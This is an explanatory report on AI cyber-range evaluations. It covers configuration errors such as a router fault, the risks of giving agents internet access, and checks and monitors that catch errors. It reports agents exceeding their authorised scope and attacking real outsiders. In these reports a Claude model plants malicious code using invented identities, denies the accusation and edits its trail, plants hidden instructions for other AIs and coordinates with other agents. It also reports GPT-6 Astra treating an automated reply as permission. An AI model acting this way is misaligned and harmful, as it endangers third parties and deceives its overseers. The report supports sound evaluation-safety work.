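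The warning deserves more weight than the pattern. Each model had a different task, a different fault in its environment and different evidence that the target was real. For example, Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, whereas the internal model eventually saw the name of a company unrelated to its task. The comparison is also distorted because Anthropic was looking for unauthorised access to real systems. A run in which a model noticed that it could reach the internet and did not use it would not have been counted as an incident. Three cases selected this way can't show how often any of the models stops in time.

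The internal model's decision to stop may also have been luck. Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, letting it continue for up to ten actions each time. It backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same, independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 more actions. If its decisions are strongly correlated, so that carrying on once makes it likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

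To get more than a handful of cases, Anthropic built simulated tests and ran eight models on them. In the first, a configuration error meant that a model could get the flag only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting a malicious package. The second consisted of programming and data tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its test environment.

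| Model | Severely harmful action in the CTF test | Attempt to cross the boundary in the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The CTF test shows no steady improvement. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The boundary test looks more encouraging, since the three newest models have the three lowest rates.

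The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor ran the tests and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. In the CTF test, the newer models acted harmfully only when they had written that the environment was a simulation, which it was. A model that would not attack a real company could therefore still score badly. Harmful behaviour may not be confined to simulations, though, because Mythos 5 was just as ready to call its surroundings a simulation when they were real.

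## What if an error makes the range easier than planned?

The errors in those tests cut agents off from their targets or connected them to the internet. An error can also let an agent succeed with less work than the designers planned. This happened on Zero Energy, where a router error let the models bypass the outer part of the network. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

### A network with no planted way in

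Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and its partners took five months to design, build and secure it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's computers and user accounts. It has three forests, which are separate installations with their own accounts and administrators, one each for corporate systems, management, and research and development. An attacker who takes over one forest doesn't automatically control the other two. Help Net Security lists further protections, including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the machines. Separate forests and a dedicated workstation make it much harder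 for a single password from a document to open every machine, as it does on the example network.

The models' one goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. The flag they had to return as proof was the password hash of the domain's built-in administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that the system stores instead of the password itself. An ordinary flag is usually worthless outside the exercise, but cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* describes this hash as a reusable credential, so a real attacker would want it too.

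| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took a little over a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took and cost about 40% as much.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

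The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This took knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. However, the earlier ranges had planted weaknesses, so models had less need for original research, and some may have been capable of more such research than they showed.

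### What the router error gave the models

AISI had planned for the models to start outside the company's network, take over some of its outer machines, and continue from there. The router error made taking over the outer machines unnecessary, because the models could make connections from their own machine that appeared to come from inside the range. This let them directly reach the protected internal services and the domain controllers, the servers that store a domain's accounts and check logins.

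They still had no login details. On the example network, step 1 gives the agent a position inside the network and a stored login. A similar router error would give it only the position. The agent could contact the file server from its own machine, but the server would still require a username and password.

Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the model "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise". That is roughly right, but an assumed compromise often means control of an employee's computer and account. The models on Zero Energy had no account, though they may have had wider network access than an employee's computer would. Firewalls limit what such a computer can reach, and a well-designed network might block it from some domain controllers.

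It is also unclear how much of the models' access came from the error alone and how much took skill. The technical report describes an error that allowed the models to imitate internal connections. If they had to notice this and work out how to use it, some of their access was due to skill. In AISI's shorter account, they had the access from the start.

AISI probably had little chance to notice the error between runs. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take more than four days if done one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. By the time the first run succeeded, others were probably already under way with the same error.

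### Which conclusions survive the error

The results can't support any claim about how well the models break in from outside. Two things have to happen for a model to solve the range as designed:

chance of solving from outside = chance of getting in × chance of reaching the goal once inside

The 12 successes out of 12 are evidence only about the second factor. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra always reached the goal from inside but got in from outside only three times in ten. It would then solve the intended range in 30% of runs, but the test would still have produced the same 12 successes.

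Even this calculation assumes that a real break-in would leave the model in the same position as the router error did. A break-in might leave the model better off if the outer machine it entered held a stored login, as the web server in the example network does, or worse off if that machine could reach only a small part of the network.

The error also makes the range's difficulty uncertain. The headline time of 5 hours and 18 minutes is for an attack that could skip the outer machines. An attack on the intended network would probably take longer and cost more, but nobody can calculate the difference from these runs.

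Two other conditions made the range easier. AISI had turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons, and the systems had only the security updates available before September 2026, so the systems were more than two months out of date by the November test. These conditions limit the result in the same way as the router error, although the missing protections were a compromise rather than an accident.

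AISI nevertheless describes the results as a minimum. Engadget quotes it as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", and AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. This is a reasonable claim about what the models can do from the position they actually had. But they might solve the intended range less often, because the router would not help them there.

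The models' work inside the network is still good evidence, and their runs count as successful attacks on it. Unlike the exposed service that gave o1-preview its flag, the router error did not reveal the hash. The models still had to get past hardened services without a login, and they did the research that impressed AISI at this stage.

The router error also weakens the comparison with The Last Ones less than one might expect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) treats the result as a sign of rapid progress since April, when a model first completed the older range. Both tests began inside the network, so neither shows whether a model can break in. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route, so solving it is the more impressive result even with the router error.

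The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret. Mathur's account says that the error helped both Astra models, and the comparison depends on whether Sol had the same help. There are three possibilities:

- Sol ran on the same faulty network and used the error. The comparison is then fair, and it concerns skill inside the network.
- Sol ran on the same faulty network but never discovered what the router allowed. The gap is still real, but Sol may have failed at the entrance, and its skill inside remains untested.
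- Sol ran on a network without the error. Its failures then came from a harder test, and the comparison is unfair.

Evaluators can tell the first case from the second by reading the transcripts, which record the systems Sol reached. An error that makes a range easier weakens the evidence from a success but strengthens the evidence from a failure, because a model that can't solve the easier version would be unlikely to solve the harder one. In the first case, the error therefore makes Sol's failure more informative. A laboratory that wants to rule out a dangerous ability can still use a model's failure on a range that turned out to be too easy.

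Other evidence suggests that the router does not fully explain the gap. FrontierCyber, a set of challenges from Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and it exploited previously unknown flaws that Sol had not identified. But both models failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges, and neither solved any in the top category, Elite. On Zero Energy, one model succeeded in every run and the other in none, which probably exaggerates the difference between them because a single pass-or-fail goal doesn't record near misses.

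AISI kept the results and described them as a test from inside the network. This was better than discarding 23 successful runs, which were still good evidence about the inner network despite the fault at its edge. AISI could do this only because it knew what the error had given the models. If evaluators know that a range was too easy but not how, they can't tell which part of the attack the score still measures.

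### Testing without a known solution

Zero Energy had no planted attack path, so the router error was harder to deal with than it would have been on a range like The Last Ones. On that range, AISI could have compared each transcript with the planted path and seen which steps the models had skipped.

AISI also had no reference solution to replay, so it couldn't confirm beforehand that the range was solvable. The National Cyber Security Centre's review of the design found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which cites another outlet's summary. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's failures would have been ambiguous, because the range might have been impossible. The Astra models' successes showed that the range could be solved, but only with the faulty router in place. Once AISI repairs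 the router, nobody will know whether the range can still be solved from outside until someone solves it that way.

Expert review is a poor substitute for a reference solution, because experts' failure to find a way through a network is weak evidence that none exists. Diario TI reports that expert review missed the router error. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar oversight in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. AISI gave AI agents the access of an ordinary researcher and told them to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a five-step route for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

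Designers could also let an AI system search for a solution before the test. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Singapore Armed Forces that does this for defence exercises. The system uses language models with full knowledge of the target and tries real attacks to find a sequence that works. If such a search succeeded on a range with no planted weaknesses, the designers would have a reference solution. If it failed, they would learn little. On a range as hard as Zero Energy, the search might need a system nearly as skilled as the models AISI wanted to test, although full knowledge of the network would help.

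Partial success is also harder to measure on a range without a planted path. AISI can count steps on The Last Ones, but on Zero Energy a model either reaches the goal or doesn't. AISI could still define milestones that don't depend on a particular route, such as the first working login or control of the first forest. These would show roughly how far Sol got, but they might not be evenly spaced in difficulty, and a model could reach the research forest without controlling the other two.

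Tests that count flaws have a similar problem. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the seven teams' AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, or 77%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The figure had been 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The organisers could calculate these percentages only because they knew how many flaws they had planted. If a network has unplanned routes through it, testers can't calculate what share of the routes an agent found, because they don't know the total.

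An error also makes it harder to tell intended solutions from unintended ones. AISI left the models free to find their own route, and they found one that used a fault in the range's router. Real companies misconfigure routers too, so one could argue that the models solved the range as AISI had asked.

But the range was meant to test the models against a particular set of defences, and the error removed one of them. Whether the shortcut is a fair discovery depends on AISI's plans for the network. If the plans had included the faulty router setting, it would have been one of the fictional company's weaknesses, and finding it would have counted in full. Because the setting differed from the plans, it was a configuration error, and the models attacked a different network from the one AISI had designed. On a range without a planted path, evaluators have no intended solution to compare with an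 unexpected result, so they need detailed plans to judge it against.

### Why AISI left out the path

AISI accepted these disadvantages because models had begun to complete its older ranges. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, AISI built a series of harder ranges after April and wanted Zero Energy to stay difficult for a long time. A planted path makes that less likely, because it guarantees a way in that people already understand. Once models can find weaknesses of that kind, the range no longer distinguishes between the strongest models.

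Because Zero Energy had no planted path, AISI could also test whether models would find routes that nobody had prepared, rather than one an expert had hidden. This is close to what OpenAI means by a Critical cyber capability, which includes carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Constantin reports that AISI considered the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The router error somewhat weakens the support for that rating, because the target was less hardened than AISI believed.

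Saving work was probably not a major reason for leaving out a planted attack path. Tung and colleagues note that creating attack paths takes a lot of expert effort, which a range without planted paths avoids. But Zero Energy still took five months, because its builders had to set up defences good enough that leaving out the path made a difference. They also had to avoid leaving an easy path by accident, which is difficult to verify.

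FrontierCyber reduces one of the disadvantages by offering many challenges at different levels of difficulty. When a model solves several Easy challenges and no Elite ones, evaluators can rule out a fault that affects the whole test, though they can't be sure that every Elite challenge has a solution. Zero Energy was a single range with a single goal, so AISI couldn't rule out such a fault before the first success.

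### Starting outside and starting inside

For the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. This would let it estimate separately the two chances that the router error mixed up. The combination of results would also help to locate problems:

| From outside | From inside | What the results would suggest |
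|---|---|---|
| Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds | The model can carry out the whole attack |
| Usually fails | Usually succeeds | Getting in is the obstacle, or there is no way in |
| Usually fails | Usually fails | The inner network is too hard for the model, or something is broken |
| Usually succeeds | Usually fails | The model may have found another shortcut past the inner defences |

The last combination would be a useful warning, because an agent that starts outside should have to do everything that an agent inside does, and more. If it does better, it has either picked up something useful on the way in, such as a login, or avoided part of the network that the designers thought it had to cross, and the transcripts would show which.

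AISI has 23 successful attacks that could serve as reference solutions for the inside start, but only if the new starting position matches the old one, with no login details and direct access to the same internal services. If AISI gives the agent an employee's account, the test becomes easier in one respect and its results can no longer be compared with those from December. If the stronger isolation blocks services that the earlier attacks relied on, those attacks may stop working, and AISI will again not know whether the range can be solved.

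The outside start has no known solution. AISI could plant one weakness in the outer machines and leave the inner network unchanged. It could then replay a known break-in to confirm that the entrance works, while the models would still have to find their own way to the research domain. However, the first stage would again measure whether a model can find a weakness that an expert has hidden.

A repaired range is also a new test, so AISI would have to run the Astra models again to compare them with later models. At the median costs, 12 runs of each Astra model would come to about $7,200. Time is a bigger constraint, because a run of GPT-6 Astra takes almost two days even when the router lets it skip the entrance.

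## Should agents in a range have internet access?

Mathur reports that AISI ran all its Zero Energy evaluations without internet access. In July 2026, AISI had deliberately left internet access on for two ranges, and some agents used it to attack people who had nothing to do with the test.

Evaluators have good reason to want outbound access, which lets machines in the range reach the public internet. Real attackers look up documentation and download tools, so a model that fails on a sealed range might have succeeded with a connection. But the connection could also let the model attack outsiders who never agreed to take part.

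### What a sealed range leaves out

AISI opened the connection in July to test models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Irregular, which sells such tests, makes a similar argument. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the company wrote in its post-mortem that models need internet access for a full test of their cyber abilities, although it had connected them by accident. Its argument doesn't show that the access has to be unrestricted.

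It is unclear how much internet access helps. In tests by Lee and colleagues, web search nearly doubled an agent's success rate, but the agent often copied flags it found online. A private range has no published solutions, so any gain would have to come from online manuals and tools. Models have already learned a lot of documentation in training, and the agent's machine usually has standard security tools. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models completed 23 attacks without a connection and built or repaired tools themselves.

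The strongest models can therefore manage without the internet, at least on that range. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret, because a connection might have helped it. Evaluators could test this by running the model on the same range with and without a connection.

Sealed ranges also leave out attacks that go through third parties. In a supply-chain attack, for example, the intruder tampers with software that the target will later install. A range can test this only if it contains a real or simulated software supplier.

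### AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July

AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. The developers' misuse filters (cyber classifiers) were switched off. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. OpenAI says AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks and had provided internet access so that the agents could download tools and the conditions would be more realistic. However, the prompt didn't include rules on how the agents could use their internet access.

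AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes, shows that the agent searched the internet for words related to the fictional setting and found a project it seems to have mistaken for part of the task. It then proposed a change containing the malicious code and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the change.

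The same agent sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One person suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. When somebody publicly warned about the code, the agent denied the accusation and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

AISI lists two other kinds of behaviour among the most significant. An agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and left accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

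In a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions that OpenAI says were not necessary to complete the range. First, it used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. Second, it made a server holding attack material reachable from the internet. The set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

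The shared accounts are a problem for the measurements as well as for outsiders. Evaluators can restore a range between attempts, but they can't restore GitHub, so a later agent may start with help that an earlier one didn't have. This makes the two models harder to compare, because their runs were not independent. AISI also says that most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. A gap as large as 9 of 43 against 1 of 35 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the models were equally likely to misbehave, but that figure assumes independent runs.

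AISI noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The behaviour had been going on since 25 July. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions as they worked.

AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI notified GitHub and other affected parties, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

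Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network, but found the attacks entirely unsurprising because the filters were off. AISI largely concedes the point about the network. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but it had judged open access an acceptable risk for cyber ranges with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The attacks are easier to call unsurprising in hindsight, since five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs.

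### What did the agents believe?

AISI can't say when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario. It calls the evidence so far mixed.

The choice of project suggests a mistake, because the agent apparently thought the software was part of the exercise. Its lies to the maintainer don't show whether it was mistaken, since an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in the test would also have had to lie to get its code approved. However, Kumari reports that Mythos 5 kept attacking after learning that its target was a real outsider.

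Unlike the agents in the Irregular incidents, these agents do not seem to have had the excuse of being falsely told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Neither AISI nor OpenAI describes such a statement. But AISI made a different configuration error. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope of the task. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but some agents used such methods even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI titled its 23 October follow-up post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, so it evidently did not attribute all of the behaviour to the set-up.

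### The same kind of attack in a simulation

AISI has since tested for this behaviour without involving outsiders, by simulating the internet. It described the test in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September. The cyber classifiers were off, as they were in July.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model proposed attacking targets outside the evaluation after AISI gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts. The model chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it, and used invented identities to persuade a reviewer to approve the code.

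According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI also tried narrower wording that limited the scope to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on the simulated internet.

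GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, while the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it gives little protection if the model treats a non-answer as a yes. The evaluators are partly to blame, since they could have tested whether the model accepts a refusal by replying with a clear "no".

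OpenAI, however, says its own tests show that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures, in which Sol exceeded the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may behave well on most tasks and badly in the situation that AISI built. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the test, so its rates don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary work. The rates also depend on skill, because the completion rate doesn't count attacks that a weaker model attempts but fails to complete. Skill can't explain the whole difference between GPT-6 Astra and the older models, though, since AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned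 attack activities more often. A score of 0% in one company's tests is therefore a poor reason to give an agent an open connection.

In the July runs, the real maintainer refused the malicious code, which ended that route. The simulated reviewer could approve it and let the attack continue. But the success rate then depends on how gullible the evaluators made the reviewer, so it could rise or fall without any change in the model.

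AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the test, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would on the real internet. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

### Why realistic detail makes real targets harder to recognise

Making a range more realistic can reduce simulation awareness, but it also makes real targets harder for an agent to recognise. The agent can identify them only by details that simulated targets lack, and each such detail becomes a less useful clue once evaluators add it to a range.

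Suppose an agent starts with a 5% chance that its target is real, the figure Mythos 5 gave when Anthropic asked. The odds are then 1 to 19. The agent now finds a database of plausible customer records. It should update its odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of real targets with such records / share of simulated targets with such records)

If every real target has such records but only one simulated target in 100 does, the odds that the target is real become 100 to 19, a probability of 84%, and the agent has strong reason to stop. If half of all simulated targets have them instead, the odds are only 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%. If all of them do, the records provide no information and the probability stays at 5%.

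Evaluators learn most about a model's behaviour when it can't tell the simulation from reality, so they want this confusion as long as the range is sealed off from the internet. If the model does reach the internet, it may be unable to recognise a real company, and the prompt will probably have told it that everything is simulated.

It is hard to remove every sign of a test. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from AISI in April 2026, describes an agent in a sandbox on AISI's research platform that identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. Such traces give a model reason to think it is being tested, but they don't show that every system it can reach belongs to the test. Although the agents in July were in an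 evaluation, the maintainer was a real person.

Evaluators can make the agent's decision easier by basing permission on scope instead of on whether a target is real. On the example network, the prompt could list the five permitted targets and forbid attacks on anything else, simulated or not. An agent that follows this rule doesn't have to guess whether a sixth machine belongs to a real company. GPT-6 Astra's attacks under the narrower wording show that a model may break such a rule, so the network also has to enforce it.

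### Five ways to handle the connection

Evaluators can give agents some of the benefits of the internet without connecting them to all of it:

| Option | What it measures | How it can distort the result | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | What the agent can do with its own knowledge and the tools supplied | Understates agents that need a missing tool or manual | Low, as long as the isolation works |
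| Local copy of packages and documents | Also how well the agent finds and uses outside material | A gap in the copy looks like a lack of skill | Low, if the copy has no live link to the internet |
| Short list of permitted sites | How well the agent uses current public material | The agent may find published solutions or another agent's leftovers | Depends on whether it can post, upload or create accounts |
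| Simulated internet | Also whether the agent attacks third parties, and how it does so | The agent may notice the simulation, and simulated people may be too easy or too hard to fool | Low, as long as the isolation works |
| Open access with live monitoring | What the agent can do in conditions closest to a real attacker's | The internet changes between runs, and agents can help each other through it | High, because a monitor may react too late |

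"Low" is accurate only if the isolation holds. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face in July through a previously unknown software flaw, so isolation can fail even when nobody has left a connection open by mistake. A local copy is therefore safer if evaluators fill it before the test, because fetching missing packages on request requires a live connection.

A list of permitted sites may restrict agents less than it seems to. Many evaluators would include GitHub because agents have ordinary reasons to download tools from it, but the Mythos 5 agent also created accounts and proposed its malicious code there. Evaluators would have to permit reading but not writing, for instance by allowing downloads while blocking logins and uploads. Even with read access alone, an agent could find messages left by earlier agents, unless the evaluators limited it to particular files.

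Live monitoring would have shortened the July incident considerably. Whether it would have protected everyone depends on its ability to block actions, not only report them. After the alert, AISI needed up to an hour to stop the runs. In the Irregular incident, the malicious package reached 15 real systems in less than an hour. With a connection this open, a monitor has to block harmful actions before they take effect, and it may have only seconds to detect them.

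Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, which discusses an article by Ava Callegari, proposes going through such options in stages. Evaluators would start with simulated networks and replicated services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for some actions. This order makes sense because each stage can reveal dangerous behaviour before the next one exposes more people to it. For example, if a model deceives a simulated maintainer in 29% of runs, evaluators should not let it contact real maintainers.

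Evaluators at AISI now have to justify internet access in each case, whereas it used to be the default on cyber ranges. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation activity. By then it had tightened its control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests.

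Open internet access is hard to justify for a range with its flag inside. The agent needs tools and documents, which a local copy can supply, and it never needs to contact third parties. Evaluators who want to know whether it would attack third parties can test that directly with a simulated internet. The one advantage of open access is that nobody has to guess what the agent will need.

Evaluators can recover part of that advantage from the transcripts of sealed runs, which record what the agent tried to download. If GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts on Zero Energy show repeated attempts to fetch the same tool, AISI could add a local copy of the tool and run the model again. If the model then succeeded, the first result would have understated what it could do with a connection. If it failed again despite having everything it had tried to download, the lack of a connection would be a much less likely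 explanation for the failure.

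## How can evaluators find and prevent configuration errors?

Most of the errors behind these incidents were simple enough to find before the tests began. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they were missed partly because the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, so no other safeguard was in place when the configuration was wrong. Evaluators can add layers by checking a range before, during and after the runs.

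### Before the runs

Each check in this table addresses an error that has already affected a real test:

| Check | Known error |
|---|---|
| Replay the reference solution and compare it with the prompt | AISI's July prompt led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed |
| Confirm that every target answers from the agent's machine and will stay up for the longest run | o1-preview's target never started, and another target shut down after 24 hours |
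| Test that forbidden connections fail | Irregular's environment was open to the internet, and o1-preview could reach a service on the host |
| Look up fictional names among real companies, domains and software packages | A fictional company shared its name with a real one, and anyone could register a package that a range document mentioned |
| Confirm the starting position | The router on Zero Energy let agents skip the outer machines |
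| State the scope and the rules on internet access truthfully | Agents in Irregular's tests read that they had no internet access when they did |
| Test the command for giving up | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to stop and couldn't |

Replaying a known attack with a script would not have been enough to catch AISI's error, because the script doesn't use the prompt. Someone also has to check whether the prompt permits each step of the attack. AISI said in August that it was adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that the intended route solves them.

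The replay should start on the agent's machine, with the agent's permissions. An engineer who tests the example network from an administrator's computer might reach the file server through a connection that the agent doesn't have.

Replaying an attack reveals missing connections but not extra ones. The reference solution still works if the firewall on the example network also lets the web server reach the research database. Evaluators therefore need a second list, of connections that should fail, and must try each one from every machine in the range. Testing only from the agent's machine would have missed one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, in which the internal research model's targets had the internet connection.

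Such a list covers only what its writers thought of. On Zero Energy, an ordinary connection attempt would have exposed the router error if the inner services were meant to be open from the start. If the models were meant to work out how to imitate internal traffic first, evaluators would have expected the attempt to fail, and the faulty router would have passed the test.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to let the model search for errors that nobody has listed. Before the evaluation, the model examines the configuration of its sandbox and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and it works without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

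Anthropic recommends testing at length, because an evaluation can consist of thousands of runs. If an agent finds a particular way out once in every 1,000 attempts, twenty trial attempts would have only a 2% chance of revealing it, but an evaluation of 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of encountering it.

Checking whether a fictional name is already in use takes less effort, but evaluators should include near matches, since the real company that Opus 4.7 attacked had almost the same name as the fictional one. Somebody can also register the name after the check, which evaluators can prevent by registering the fictional domain themselves. A shared name does no harm on a properly sealed range, so this check matters mainly when another check has failed.

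Evaluators should phrase limits in the prompt as instructions. Anthropic's example is "You should not access the internet" in place of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim of no access becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

A clear prompt is not a substitute for blocking internet access. In July, AISI's prompt named permitted and forbidden systems but set no rules for using the internet, and some agents went beyond the scope anyway. The same month, Anthropic thought it likely that Claude would never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained the scope, which looks optimistic given AISI's experience.

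### During the runs

A sealed range needs only one outside connection, the one to the model itself. Evaluators can therefore set a simple alarm for any other traffic to a public address, since such traffic means that something is wrong, whatever the agent intended. Such an alarm could have exposed the fault in Irregular's environment in January, months before Anthropic found it.

When evaluators deliberately allow internet access, they can't distinguish a harmless download from an attack by network traffic alone, so they need a monitor that also follows the agent's reasoning and commands. Anthropic recommends giving this monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can alert a person and end the run when the agent goes outside that scope. The monitor Anthropic built for its own evaluations also blocks the suspicious action before it takes effect.

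The filters that protect the public don't work for this purpose, because they would stop an evaluation almost as soon as it started. When Anthropic ran its cyber filters over the transcripts of three incidents, each filter triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack.

Anthropic also tried the filter that keeps its coding agent from doing unintended damage. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that attack closely resembled an ordinary CTF exercise. A monitor for hacking tests has to let some attacks through, and without a list of permitted targets it has little basis for deciding which ones to block.

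Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Detecting that behaviour is a necessary test but an easy one, because Anthropic built the monitors after the incidents and knew what to look for.

Evaluators also need to know whether the targets still work. A program outside the agent's control can try to use each target every few minutes. It needs to do more than check that the machine is on, because a file server can respond and still fail to open a document. Such a program would have detected both the target that shut down after 24 hours and the one that an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made unreachable.

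A run is void if the environment shut down the target, but it can reasonably count as a failure if the agent broke the target, because a clumsy attacker can also lose access to a real network this way. Evaluators need logs that show which happened.

They should write down the rules for stopping before they see any results:

- **The agent acts outside the scope.** End the run, keep the evidence, and find out whether other runs have the same opportunity. In July AISI stopped all related evaluations and also disabled internal access to its most capable models.
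- **A target fails.** Pause the run and save its state. Declare it void if the environment caused the failure, even if the agent has already returned a flag.
- **A monitor or a log stops recording.** Pause the run, because nobody can later establish what the agent did in the gap.

Without such rules, evaluators may be quicker to look for a fault when a result surprises them, and the score will move towards what they expected.

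Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also called for real-time oversight. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* quotes him as saying that detecting incidents after the fact will not be enough.

### What to tell an agent whose target seems broken

The prompt should give the agent an acceptable way to stop, such as: "If a fault has made this task impossible, describe the evidence and end the task with the following command. You will not be penalised."

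Evaluators should tell the agent from the start that it may stop. With a similar instruction, the internal research model always gave up soon after losing its target. When Anthropic restarted the run from a later point, where the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. A failed health check is therefore a good time to remind the agent that it may stop.

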